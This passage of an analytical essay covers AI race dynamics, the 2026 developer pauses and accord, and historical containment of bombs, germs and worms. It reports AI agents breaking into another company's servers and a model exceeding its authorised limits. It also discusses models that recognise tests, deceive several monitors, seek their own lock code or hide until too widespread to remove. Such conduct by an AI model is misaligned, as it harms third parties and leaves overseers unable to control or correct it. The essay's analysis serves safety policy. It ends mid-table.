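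A serious argument for the change is that if a careful company stops and careless ones continue, the careless ones will build the most powerful AI. But this argument depends on rivals being just as careless when they have less reason to hurry. In the example with capabilities of 1.0 and 0.8, if the leader could commit to taking full precautions whatever happened, the second team would win with a safety level of almost 0.8, and the chance of disaster would be about 20% instead of 60%. The leader's expected payoff from its rival's victory would be about 0.4, the same as from winning the race.

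In the model, one team's unconditional promise can make everyone safer even if that team loses. This result depends heavily on enmity. If enmity were 1, the leader would get nothing from its rival's success and would do better to race. The result also depends on the rival using the extra time to be careful, and a real competitor that didn't believe in the danger might win the customers without taking any more care.

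### The pauses of 2026

The companies' response to the break-ins was more encouraging. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. After further incidents in September, OpenAI said it would pause other training and tool use for its most capable models, and would resume training only once it was confident it had additional safeguards.

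*The Wall Street Journal* then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. A developer loses more by giving up a finished product than by delaying an experiment, especially when competitors are about to release their own. OpenAI's decision shows that competition does not always force developers to ignore danger.

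But these pauses mostly followed public embarrassments. A company that had just attacked another company's servers had legal and commercial reasons to be careful, whatever its rivals did. The pauses show that visible failures can make developers more careful, at least for a few weeks. They are weaker evidence of how careful developers are before anything goes wrong, when competition has more influence.

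In his September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Dario Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination among companies on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the first. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match that commitment, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg implied that companies didn't need to coordinate a slowdown, although Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns.

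The companies were quickest to promise to admit evaluators, the step that would slow them down least. Evaluators may find problems that cause delays, but admitting them doesn't itself slow anyone down. Amodei left the speed limit to joint action, as the models would lead us to expect. Each developer might want everyone to slow down but be reluctant to do so alone.

On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and can't be enforced in court, though Trump called it "morally binding". An auditor could still help if it reassured each company that the others were being careful without revealing how far they had got, because in the race models, knowing a rival's capability can lead developers to cut corners.

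The rivalry continued after the accord. Anthropic later commented that "you can't do safety from second place". *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, discusses a list of the company's remarks and actions that its critic Nathan Calvin objected to, including this comment, computing deals worth $500 billion, and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Amodei replied with a list of costly decisions that point the other way, such as delaying the Mythos model, refusing to sell to companies based in China, and the dispute with the Pentagon.

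### Anthropic's delay in November

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay and announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling this "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, six weeks would be almost half of it. Amodei also wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, which would make it better evidence of voluntary care than the summer's pauses.

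Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that, besides delaying its next model, the company was moving more than 100 additional employees, including some senior technical leaders, to safety and security work and had fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Eadicicco (2026) adds in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that it had paused the general release of new advanced models.

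Even a purely selfish competitor would have reason to do some of this work. Anthropic wanted the time partly to protect its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft, which could quickly eliminate the company's lead. Competition can therefore encourage security while discouraging other kinds of care, such as studying whether a model's aims match its makers' intentions. Anthropic said it was working on both security and this kind of study.

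Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* gives the sceptic's view. Anthropic is the only source for both the original date and the delay, and it alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. Its shares had begun trading on 19 November, eleven days before the essay. It had released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models ten days before that, so the delay did not stop it from selling new products. Even so, the author believes Anthropic did move the date, because its October filing for investors mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there carries legal risk.

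In the same filing, the developer warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". This is the central assumption of *Racing to the Precipice*. Because the developer had a legal duty to be accurate, the warning shows that a leading developer expects a real trade-off, though it doesn't prove that every precaution involves one.

Anthropic also introduced a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research aimed at making later models more capable. Safety research is exempt, and Tech Trenches objects that the company itself decides which research counts as safety research. Amodei wants Congress to require every leading laboratory to wait 60 to 90 days.

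The difference between those periods is a crude measure of competitive pressure. Anthropic will wait two weeks on its own but thinks everyone should wait four to six times as long. The difference could have other explanations, since Amodei may think less careful companies need more time, and proposing a delay is easier than carrying one out. But if competition had no effect on how much care Anthropic took, it would be strange for the company to wait so much less than it thinks wise.

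Amodei believes competition can also improve safety, and he calls his strategy for this a "race to the top". When someone takes a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do this, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi finds this plausible but points out that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, which encourages others to do the same. The strategy would do more harm than good if the practices that spread were much too weak for the systems the race produced.

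### A military programme

All this restraint came from companies that answer to customers, employees, investors and the press. A government that took over the race might take either more care or less.

The models give some support to a government programme. A state could merge its laboratories, so that developers only a few months apart would no longer be rivals. If capabilities are public and span the earlier range, the chance of disaster is 27% for five companies with enmity of 0.5 and 23% for two national projects with enmity of 1. In this example, having fewer competitors slightly outweighs their greater hostility. A government also has no quarterly results to protect, can order a halt without the agreement of domestic competitors, and has to care about harm to its own citizens.

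Secrecy is harder to assess. It could keep both sides calmer by hiding that the race is close, as the models suggest. Emery-Xu and his co-authors give the example of South Africa, which secretly built six nuclear weapons without prompting its rivals to join a race. But secrecy also allows bluffing. Nikita Khrushchev's boast in 1957 that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages" helped create the "missile gap" scare. In 1961, American officials learned that the Soviet Union had only four intercontinental missiles, while the United States had 40.

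Military secrecy would also weaken the pressures that encouraged care in 2026. Outsiders would find it harder to notice break-ins, and engineers could not tell a rival laboratory that they had declined to work there because of its safety practices. The programme would have only one customer, who would badly want the technology. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic depended on a private company's freedom to refuse, and officials running their own project would not have the same freedom.

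When Emery-Xu and colleagues modeled a race between states that differ in how much they mind a disaster, the more careful state reduced its own safety in response to a less careful rival. They suggest that democracies would generally be the more careful states. If so, American officials might take more risks in a race with China than in one with Britain, even if they disliked those risks just as much.

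Deadlines may be the greatest problem, because a programme can keep hurrying after its reason to hurry has gone. The Manhattan Project began largely out of fear of a German bomb. According to Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner cited by Emery-Xu and his co-authors, the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war. The United States also kept building missiles after its officials learned that they were far ahead of the Soviet Union, and four years later it had more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles.

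## How well were earlier dangerous technologies contained?

Governments have often tried to develop something dangerous and keep it from getting out. They have had to contain knowledge, such as bomb designs, material, such as enriched uranium, and things that spread by themselves, such as viruses and computer worms. An advanced AI system resembles all three in some way, because spies can steal the methods for making it, it runs on scarce chips, and it might copy itself to other computers.

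States lost control of knowledge quickly but guarded nuclear material fairly well. Accidents were common even in organisations that took safety seriously. Most did limited harm, sometimes through good design and sometimes through luck.

### The secret of the bomb

The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted four years. Several people at Los Alamos passed secrets to Moscow. In June 1945, a month before the first test, the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The first Soviet bomb, which exploded in August 1949, was largely a copy of that design. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025) cites these leaks as a reason to doubt that a superintelligence project could stay secret.

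The Americans also underestimated Soviet progress. Three weeks after the Soviet test, CIA analysts had not yet learned of it and still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb.

Historians usually estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two in building an atomic bomb. It had excellent physicists, and everyone knew after Hiroshima that a bomb was possible. A later experiment confirmed that the design was not much of a barrier. In 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory in California asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from published sources. By 1967 they had a design that experts thought would work.

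### Uranium and plutonium

Nuclear weapons spread slowly. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Treaties, alliances and the fear of retaliation helped, and so did the difficulty of making fissile material. More than four-fifths of the Manhattan Project's money went to the sites that produced enriched uranium and plutonium, while Los Alamos, which designed the bombs, received about 4%.

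In the 1970s the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took designs for uranium centrifuges from the Netherlands, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Libya bought equipment and a bomb design, but when it gave up its weapons program in 2003 it still lacked the factories, skilled staff and enriched uranium it needed to build a bomb.

Restricting advanced chips might help contain AI as restricting uranium helped contain nuclear weapons, since chips are also scarce and hard to make. But a stolen AI model is much closer to a finished weapon than a stolen bomb design is, because the thief can skip training, the most expensive part, and needs only enough chips to run the model. Chip restrictions could therefore slow a rival training its own system but do much less to stop one that had copied another's.

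### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In 1942, before the Manhattan Project tested the first atomic bomb, Edward Teller asked a small group of colleagues at Berkeley whether such a bomb might set the air on fire. The atmosphere is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. If that energy made more nuclei fuse, the reaction might spread around the world, and nobody would survive to learn from the mistake.

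Hans Bethe, who later headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, described what followed in a 1991 interview, and Horgan published the transcript in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. J. Robert Oppenheimer was alarmed enough to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe meanwhile worked through the problem and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely". Los Alamos later gave the problem to another physicist, Emil Konopinski, who studied it in more detail.

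The reaction could spread only if hot air gained energy from fusion faster than it lost energy as radiation. A 1946 report by three of the project's physicists, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, found that the losses would always be greater. Where the physicists were unsure, they assumed the worst. For example, nobody had measured how often colliding nitrogen nuclei react, so they assumed a rate close to the highest that the size of the nuclei allowed.

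Even on these assumptions, the air would lose energy at least 1.6 times as fast as it gained it. The margin was that narrow only at about 100 billion degrees, and no bomb then planned could heat enough air to that temperature.

Bethe (2020), in an article that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* republished after his death, uses stars as a separate check. Such reactions are very slow inside stars, even though conditions there favour them more than conditions around a bomb do. The sun would take several million years to use up its carbon, even if nothing replaced it.

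The physicists feared that Germany would get a bomb first, but they still stopped to ask whether their own could destroy the world. This is the most encouraging precedent for careful work during a race. But a handful of people settled the question in secret, and Daniel Ellsberg found no evidence that they ever told the civilian government about it. The 1946 report called further work highly desirable, because its argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

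### Compton's acceptable risk

It is doubtful that anyone at the time used the limit on acceptable risk that people often attribute to Compton. The story comes from his interview with the novelist Pearl Buck, published in 1959. According to Horgan, Buck reported that Compton approved the test after calculating odds of slightly less than one in three million. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* reports instead that he decided to go ahead only if the chance was below three in a million, which is nine times as high. Bethe later said that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there had been no chance at all.

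About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so even a three-in-a-million chance of killing them all equals about 7,000 expected deaths, not counting people who would never have been born.

A very small risk estimate is also only as reliable as the calculation behind it. Suppose that one in a thousand such calculations contains a serious mistake, and that the chance of disaster is 1% when it does. Mistakes alone would add a risk of ten in a million, more than three times the supposed limit. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made this point in 2010 about physicists' assurances that particle colliders were safe.

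Bomb designers made serious mistakes. In March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb that yielded about 15 megatons instead of the expected six or so, because its designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would hardly react. Fallout poisoned Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

In PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*, the physicist Max Tegmark asks AI companies to make a similar calculation and work out a "Compton constant", the probability of losing control of a superintelligence. His own estimate for a highly advanced AI is 90%. Such estimates would at least let people see whether developers were risking everyone's lives. But the bomb's designers could rely on well-tested physics and observations of the stars, whereas nobody has an established theory that predicts what a superintelligence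 would do. Any estimate is therefore mostly a person's judgment, and two companies could in good faith arrive at very different figures.

### Goldsboro

On 24 January 1961, a B-52 bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs of about four megatons each broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina. The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) describes what engineers at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, found when they examined the wreckage.

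The crew had left both bombs on "safe". As the aircraft twisted apart, it pulled out pins that only the crew was supposed to remove. One bomb then behaved much as if someone had dropped it on purpose. Its generator started, its parachute opened, and its timer ran. The impact with the ground triggered a firing signal, but a single switch, still set to "safe", prevented a nuclear explosion.

The second bomb's parachute didn't open, so it never finished arming itself. The impact turned its switch to "armed" but also broke the switch's contacts, so the bomb could not have fired through it.

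Parker Jones, a safety expert at Sandia, later wrote that the one switch "stood between the United States and a major catastrophe". Some people at the laboratory preferred to say that the bomb had worked as designed, which was true in the sense that the last safeguard worked. But *The final switch* (Wellerstein, 2013) quotes an internal Sandia film that reported some 30 other incidents in which switches of this type had operated by accident.

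Officials had been much more confident before the accident. In 1958 the Joint Chiefs of Staff called the risk of an accidental explosion a "negligible factor", partly because a bomb could go off only if four separate mechanisms operated. If each had a one-in-a-hundred chance of failing in a crash, and they failed independently, all four would fail once in 100 million crashes.

When a bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961, the four safety switches on one of its hydrogen bombs did not fail independently. The *Los Angeles Times*' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013) reports that one switch gave no protection in the air and the breakup disabled two more. Only one switch was left to prevent a detonation, so if each switch had a one-in-a-hundred chance of failing, the risk in such a crash would be one in a hundred. An AI laboratory could likewise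 underestimate its risk by counting several monitoring systems as separate safeguards when one clever model could deceive them all.

### Slow learning

Sandia had known about some of these weaknesses before the crash. A 1959 study there discussed ways to make the same switch safer, and concluded that as long as the armed forces wanted bombs ready for immediate use, safety would be "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages". The armed services were reluctant to give the study's main author accident data, and he asked the Pentagon to report every accident to the civilian agency responsible for the bombs.

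Practice changed slowly after Goldsboro. The United States kept flying nuclear-armed bombers around the clock until 1968, stopping only after further crashes in Spain and Greenland (Arms Control Wonk, 2013). Around the same time, officials adopted a new standard that capped the annual risk of an accidental explosion at one in a million for an arsenal of at least 10,000 weapons.

In the mid-1970s Sandia's experts couldn't show whether nuclear weapons met the safety standard, and for some kinds of accident they couldn't calculate how unsafe a weapon was. Senior officials decided that more studies and gradual improvement would be enough, since no bomb had yet gone off by accident. Sandia's experts found this disturbing and identified four types of weapon that needed urgent attention. The Pentagon accepted their recommendations in principle in 1979, eighteen years after the Goldsboro accident.

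The public had even less chance to judge the danger. People near Goldsboro knew about the crash, and a popular book described the near miss, though with errors. But Jones's assessment remained secret until 2013, when the journalist Eric Schlosser obtained it through a freedom of information request. Until then, officials could dismiss warnings from outsiders, who had no way to prove them.

### Coded locks

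Coded locks, which keep a bomb from working until someone enters the right number, are perhaps the best-known nuclear safeguard. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Goldsboro B-52 Crash* (2022) presents them partly as a response to the risk of accidents. However, the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), in which Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons assigned to NATO, is mainly about people. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, wanted to stop a deranged individual, an ally or an American unit from using a bomb without permission.

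Wiesner thought the available locks would probably stop a single deranged person. He did not think they would reliably stop a group that had seized a bomb and had time to work on it, because that would require weapons that destroyed themselves when tampered with.

The coded locks on nuclear weapons were a compromise between safety and readiness. The Joint Chiefs had argued that no single device could be expected to increase both. Wiesner replied that in an emergency, headquarters could give the code to the officer guarding the weapon, which would restore the old arrangement. A safeguard that commanders can relax in a crisis may be weakest when it is most needed. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, later claimed that the Air Force had set the codes on its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros for years so that nothing would delay a launch, but the Air Force denies this.

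Developers would have to protect a lock on an AI system against the system itself as well as against thieves. Unlike a bomb, an AI system that wanted to be free of its lock might look for the code or persuade someone to enter it.

### Normal accidents and high reliability

One of the two well-known theories of how organisations manage dangerous technology is "normal accidents", which the sociologist Charles Perrow developed after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. He argued that some accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in ways that nobody can fully foresee, and where one failure leads to the next before anyone can intervene. Adding safety devices may not help, because they make the system more complex.

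High reliability theorists are more optimistic. They studied organisations such as air traffic control and the US Navy's aircraft carriers, which do dangerous work with few serious accidents. They attribute this record to leaders who put safety first, backup equipment, constant training, and careful learning from mistakes. *High reliability organizations* (2019), an essay on industrial safety, quotes the political scientist Scott Sagan's summary of their view, which is that well-designed organisations can "compensate for well-known human frailties" even though people aren't perfectly rational.

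Sagan compared the two theories with the history of American nuclear weapons in his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*. He found many previously unknown close calls in the archives and came to favour Perrow's theory. *Limits of safety*, a short summary, gives three reasons. Backup devices can share a hidden weakness, as they did at Goldsboro. Failures can spread quickly from one part of a system to another. Members of an organisation also have their own interests, which limit what they learn from accidents.

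The best evidence for the optimists is that no nuclear weapon has exploded by accident in about 80 years. But this record can't show that the risk is anywhere near as low as one in a million. Even with a risk of 3.7% a year, there would be about a 5% chance of 80 years without an accidental explosion. Estimating the danger requires looking at the near misses, which suggest that luck played a considerable part.

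Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) argue in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that normal accident theory and high reliability theory are both inadequate for complex systems, and that engineers should analyse the safety of the whole system. The Goldsboro accident supports their point that reliable parts don't guarantee safety. The bomb was so dangerous because its parachute, timer and generator all worked reliably.

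Civil nuclear power has a better record than Perrow's theory might suggest. According to a survey from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, it is safer overall than most other ways of generating electricity, even counting the disasters at Chernobyl and Fukushima, but the industry has learned from accidents only "spottily", especially across borders.

The AI break-ins of 2026 look more like the accidents Perrow described, because OpenAI's agents worked together in unexpected ways and attacked Hugging Face before people at OpenAI understood what was happening. High reliability also takes practice. An aircraft carrier's crew lands planes thousands of times in much the same way, but an AI developer works with a new and more capable model every few months.

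### Anthrax, smallpox and SARS

In April 1979 a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax spores. At least 66 people died, most of whom lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons organisation Biopreparat, said that workers had removed a clogged filter and that the next shift started the machinery without it.

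The Soviet Union had promised by treaty not to develop biological weapons, so it had a strong reason to lie about the 1979 anthrax leak in Sverdlovsk. It blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB confiscated hospital records. Some respected Western scientists found the story plausible. President Boris Yeltsin admitted only in 1992 that the military was responsible. During those 13 years, other laboratories could not learn from the accident, and the programme that caused it continued.

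Accidents also happened in laboratories that weren't secret. In 1978, a year after smallpox had stopped spreading naturally, it infected Janet Parker, a medical photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory at the University of Birmingham. She died, and her mother had a mild case. Government advisers had twice inspected the laboratory and allowed its work to continue, though its facilities fell well below the required standard. How the virus reached Parker is still disputed. In the following years, laboratories around the world destroyed their smallpox samples or sent them to one of two approved centres.

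SARS, a respiratory disease that killed 774 people in 2003, escaped from laboratories in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing within a year of the epidemic's end. The Singapore and Taipei escapes infected one researcher each. In Beijing, two researchers caught it, and the virus spread from one of them to seven other people.

One escaped virus probably caused a pandemic. In 1977 an H1N1 influenza virus reappeared after 20 years. It was so similar to strains from around 1950 that many virologists think it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. It had spread around the world before anyone understood what had happened, and it continued to circulate until 2009. Scientists still disagree about whether Covid-19 began with a laboratory accident.

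### Asilomar

Biologists have also taken precautions before an accident happened. In the early 1970s they learned to combine DNA from different species, and some feared that a bacterium carrying the wrong genes might cause cancer or resist antibiotics. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked researchers everywhere to postpone the riskiest experiments. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar, in California, to decide how the work could safely resume.

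They agreed to match precautions to the estimated risk. Low-risk experiments required little more than ordinary good practice, the most dangerous ones needed sealed rooms with filtered air, and a few were not to be done at all. As a second kind of containment, they recommended using bacteria so weakened that they could hardly survive outside the laboratory. An AI model that could run only on its owner's chips would be a rough equivalent.

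The US government turned these ideas into formal guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them as experience suggested the risks were lower than feared. No known epidemic has come from this kind of research. That might mean the precautions worked, or that most of the experiments were never very dangerous. James Watson, who signed the 1974 letter, later thought the scientists had overreacted.

Anthropic loosely modelled its AI safety levels on the biosafety levels used in laboratories, but AI developers have weaker evidence for assigning a level. Biologists rely largely on what a microbe has done to people and animals, whereas AI developers must estimate what a new model could do from tests that it may recognise as tests.

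Asilomar worked in favourable conditions. Relatively few laboratories could do the experiments, most depended on public money, and waiting a few months did them little harm. It did not restrain military programmes. Soviet scientists attended the conference, but their government was secretly expanding its work on biological weapons at the time, and that work came to include genetic engineering.

### Stuxnet, WannaCry and NotPetya

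Computer worms are the closest precedent for an AI system that copies itself. Stuxnet, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant whose control system was not connected to the internet. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay on historical analogies for superintelligence, emphasises that the operators saw false readings and didn't understand what was happening until the damage was done. The worm then spread well beyond the plant, and a security company in Belarus discovered it in 2010.

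The US National Security Agency (NSA) later lost control of one of its hacking tools. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017, and within three months two worms had used it. WannaCry, which the American and British governments blamed on North Korea, disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts and cost the health service an estimated £92 million. NotPetya, which the same governments blamed on the Russian military, was aimed at Ukraine but spread to companies worldwide, including a Russian oil company. The shipping firm Maersk alone lost up to $300 million.

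Microsoft had published a fix before the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, but many organisations had not installed it. Six weeks after the widely reported WannaCry attack, NotPetya still reached enough unprotected computers to do far more damage. An AI developer cannot assume that others will quickly repair a weakness once someone has found it.

The NSA has more money and experience in keeping digital secrets than any AI company, yet it still lost some. This makes it harder to believe that a private laboratory could protect a valuable model from a determined government for long.

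The escapes ended in very different ways:

| Escape | Reach | What limited it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthrax, Sverdlovsk, 1979 | At least 66 deaths | Anthrax rarely passes from person to person |
| Smallpox, Birmingham, 1978 | Two cases, one death | Isolation and vaccination |
| SARS, Beijing, 2004 | Nine cases, one death | Tracing and quarantining hundreds of contacts |
| H1N1 influenza, 1977 (probable escape) | Worldwide | Existing immunity in people over about 20 |
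| Stuxnet, found in 2010 | About 100,000 computers | Its makers designed it to damage only particular equipment |
| WannaCry, 2017 | More than 200,000 computers | A researcher happened to trigger a built-in off switch |
| NotPetya, 2017 | About $10 billion in damage | Some companies had backups and up-to-date software |

In most cases, once a germ or computer program had escaped, its own characteristics limited the harm, and the quality of the laboratory's containment mattered less. SARS was relatively easy to stop because people usually passed it on only once they were visibly ill. Influenza spreads too fast to be stopped by isolating people once they look ill.

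### How far the analogies hold

This history offers a reasonable case that people can manage dangerous technology. Containment failed repeatedly, but almost every failure was survivable, and safeguards usually improved afterwards. Anyone who argues that a single escape must be fatal has to explain why AI would be different.

This evidence is biased, though, because it can't include the worst possible case. If an earlier technology had wiped out humanity, nobody would be here to record the failure. We can still learn from smaller accidents, which were frequent.

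The most important difference is that a superintelligence could plan, which bombs and microbes cannot do. AI Frontiers observes that nuclear weapons need human operators, while a superintelligence would act by itself. For the reasons behind Bostrom's treacherous turn, a capable system might also hide until it was too widespread to remove, whereas SARS could not hold back its symptoms until it had spread to every city. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* therefore looks to history for opponents who did plan, such as Hernán Cortés, who defeated the Aztec Empire with a small force by exploiting its divisions and finding local allies.

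This comparison also has problems. Cortés depended on thousands of those allies, and disease greatly weakened the Aztecs. The essay also includes only examples in which the weaker side lost. Such cases can show that a small, well-organised group sometimes overcomes a large society, but they can't show how often this happens, because the essay leaves out the expeditions that failed.

AI also differs from nuclear weapons in that, like a computer worm, it is easy to copy. A state that wants a second bomb needs more uranium, but anyone with a model can easily copy it. Recovering one stolen copy does not contain the model if there are others. However, large models can run in fewer places than worms can. The WannaCry worm could run on an old office computer, while the most capable AI models need powerful chips that are mostly in data centres, whose owners might notice unexpected use. This protection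 would weaken if developers found ways to run equally capable models on ordinary machines.

AI also has far more civilian uses than nuclear weapons or anthrax. Governments could restrict plutonium without inconveniencing many people, but strict limits on AI would affect hospitals, schools and most businesses. But civilian use also gives many more people a reason to find and report faults. Commercial aviation became very safe partly because investigators publish what they learn from crashes. AI Frontiers argues that a secret military project would prevent the open research needed to make AI safe, and Goldsboro and Sverdlovsk support that concern.

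The history of bombs and germs is mostly evidence about people who could try again after a failure, and engineers learned many of the safeguards from accidents. If each attempt at a new safeguard has an independent 90% chance of working, the chance of five failures in a row is only 1 in 100,000, but if the first failure is fatal, the chance of disaster is 1 in 10.

AI developers can also learn from failures, as long as the failures involve systems too weak to do lasting harm. OpenAI improved its monitoring after the attack on Hugging Face. But the Pentagon took seven years after Goldsboro to stop flying armed bombers on constant alert, and AI developers might replace their models dozens of times in that period. Lessons from weak systems would also have to apply to stronger ones. Monitoring that works on today's AI agents may fail on more capable ones, whereas a filter that stops one strain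 of anthrax will stop another.

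## Is racing in a state's own interest?

Racing to build superintelligence could be dangerous and still be a state's best choice, if the alternative is letting a rival win. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher and the best-known advocate of racing, accepts that a superintelligence might escape control, but he thinks a large American lead is the best protection against that.

### The case for racing

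In *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series, Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would give a country the equivalent of billions of brilliant scientists, who could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares the result to the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in technology and won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a few months might be enough during a rapid intelligence explosion.

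If Aschenbrenner is right, losing the race could be permanent. Past dictators had to fear coups and uprisings because they relied on soldiers and police who might disobey, but an army of robots could be perfectly obedient. He expects China to compete seriously once its leaders see what is at stake. China could build power stations and data centres faster than the United States and steal the American algorithms it lacks.

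His argument about safety is harder to dismiss, because it starts from the same fear as the case for restraint. He argues that if two rivals were only two months apart, neither would dare to stop. With a two-year lead, the leader could "cash in" part of it by pausing for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to check its systems, or by moving much of its computing power to alignment research. *Racing to the Precipice* supports him on this point, because in its model the leader's level of safety rises with its lead.

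A large lead would also strengthen America's position in negotiations. Aschenbrenner proposes that the United States offer China a deal once it is clear that America will win. China would accept rules on safety and on the spread of superintelligence in return for a share of the peaceful benefits and a guarantee that nobody would interfere in its affairs. His precedent is the nuclear non-proliferation regime, which offered countries help with civilian nuclear technology if they gave up the bomb.

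He considers a treaty before that point "fanciful". In the 1980s the superpowers could safely reduce their nuclear arsenals because each kept thousands of weapons, so a side that secretly built a few more would have gained little. If both had disarmed completely, a few secret bombs would have been decisive. He thinks an agreement not to build superintelligence would resemble complete disarmament, because even a short secret programme might give one side a decisive advantage.

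### Keeping a lead and spending it

Aschenbrenner's plan needs a lead of about two years, but Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that the lead was seven months. He admits that China could also steal much of any lead, and wants the government to lock down the laboratories. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that this could happen quickly. They cite a scale of five security levels, the highest of which would withstand the best-funded government hackers. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three, and no fix would get them to level four or five within a few months.

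A rival can also catch up without breaking in. If the leader sells the public access to its model, the rival can train its own model on that model's answers, a technique called distillation. And if each improvement takes more resources than the last, the rival can catch up more easily than the leader can move ahead.

Racing might not give a state more time for safety, even if it had a two-year lead. Suppose that developing superintelligence would take eight years at a careful pace and four years at a racing pace. A state that raced and then spent its whole lead on safety would have six years to solve alignment instead of eight. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out, doubling the speed of development halves the time researchers have with each generation of AI.

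Advocates of racing can reply that later years of research are worth more, because researchers learn most from systems close to the ones they fear and can use those systems as assistants. In the example, the careful pace would allow two years with the most advanced quarter of the systems. Racing would allow one year with them, and the pause would add two more. So if only the time with these systems matters, racing is better, provided that the racer really does pause.

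There are reasons to doubt that a leading state would use its lead to pause for safety work. After telling its citizens for years that every month counted, the government would have to announce that it could spare six months. It might not know how large its lead was, just as the CIA misjudged Soviet progress towards an atomic bomb. Much safety research also consists of tests meant to show when developers should stop, and these are of little use to a state that has made itself unable to stop.

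The rival may also attack before the race ends. Aschenbrenner's offer would reach China just as it realised it was about to lose, when it would have most reason to attack. He intends the offer partly to prevent such an attack, but for it to work, China would have to trust a promise from a country that would soon be able to break it without consequences.

In 1995, James Fearon described such commitment problems as one of the two main reasons why rational states fight even when a settlement would leave both better off. Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies this theory to superintelligence and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war. A large and obvious lead might therefore make an accident less likely but a war more likely.

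Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a state can avoid this risk only if its rivals don't understand what superintelligence could do, don't know how close the state is to building it, or believe that they might win. None of these conditions helps Aschenbrenner's argument much. Rivals who didn't understand superintelligence wouldn't be racing to build it, so there would be no need to race against them. A project that needed enormous amounts of electricity and chips would be hard to hide. And if rivals had a real hope of winning, the race would be too close for the leader to spend any time on safety.

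### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma

Game theorists describe the choice between racing and restraint in two main ways. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to a race. The table below uses numbers from *Against racing to AGI*, with the American payoff first in each cell and the Chinese second.

| Prisoner's dilemma | China holds back | China races |
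|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. The United States therefore races in either case. China reasons the same way, so both race and get 2, when both could have had 3 by holding back. Trust alone can't solve the problem, because a state that was certain its rival would hold back would still race.

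In a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, each side prefers restraint as long as the other is restrained too. Katzke and Futerman illustrate it with these numbers:

| Trust dilemma | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
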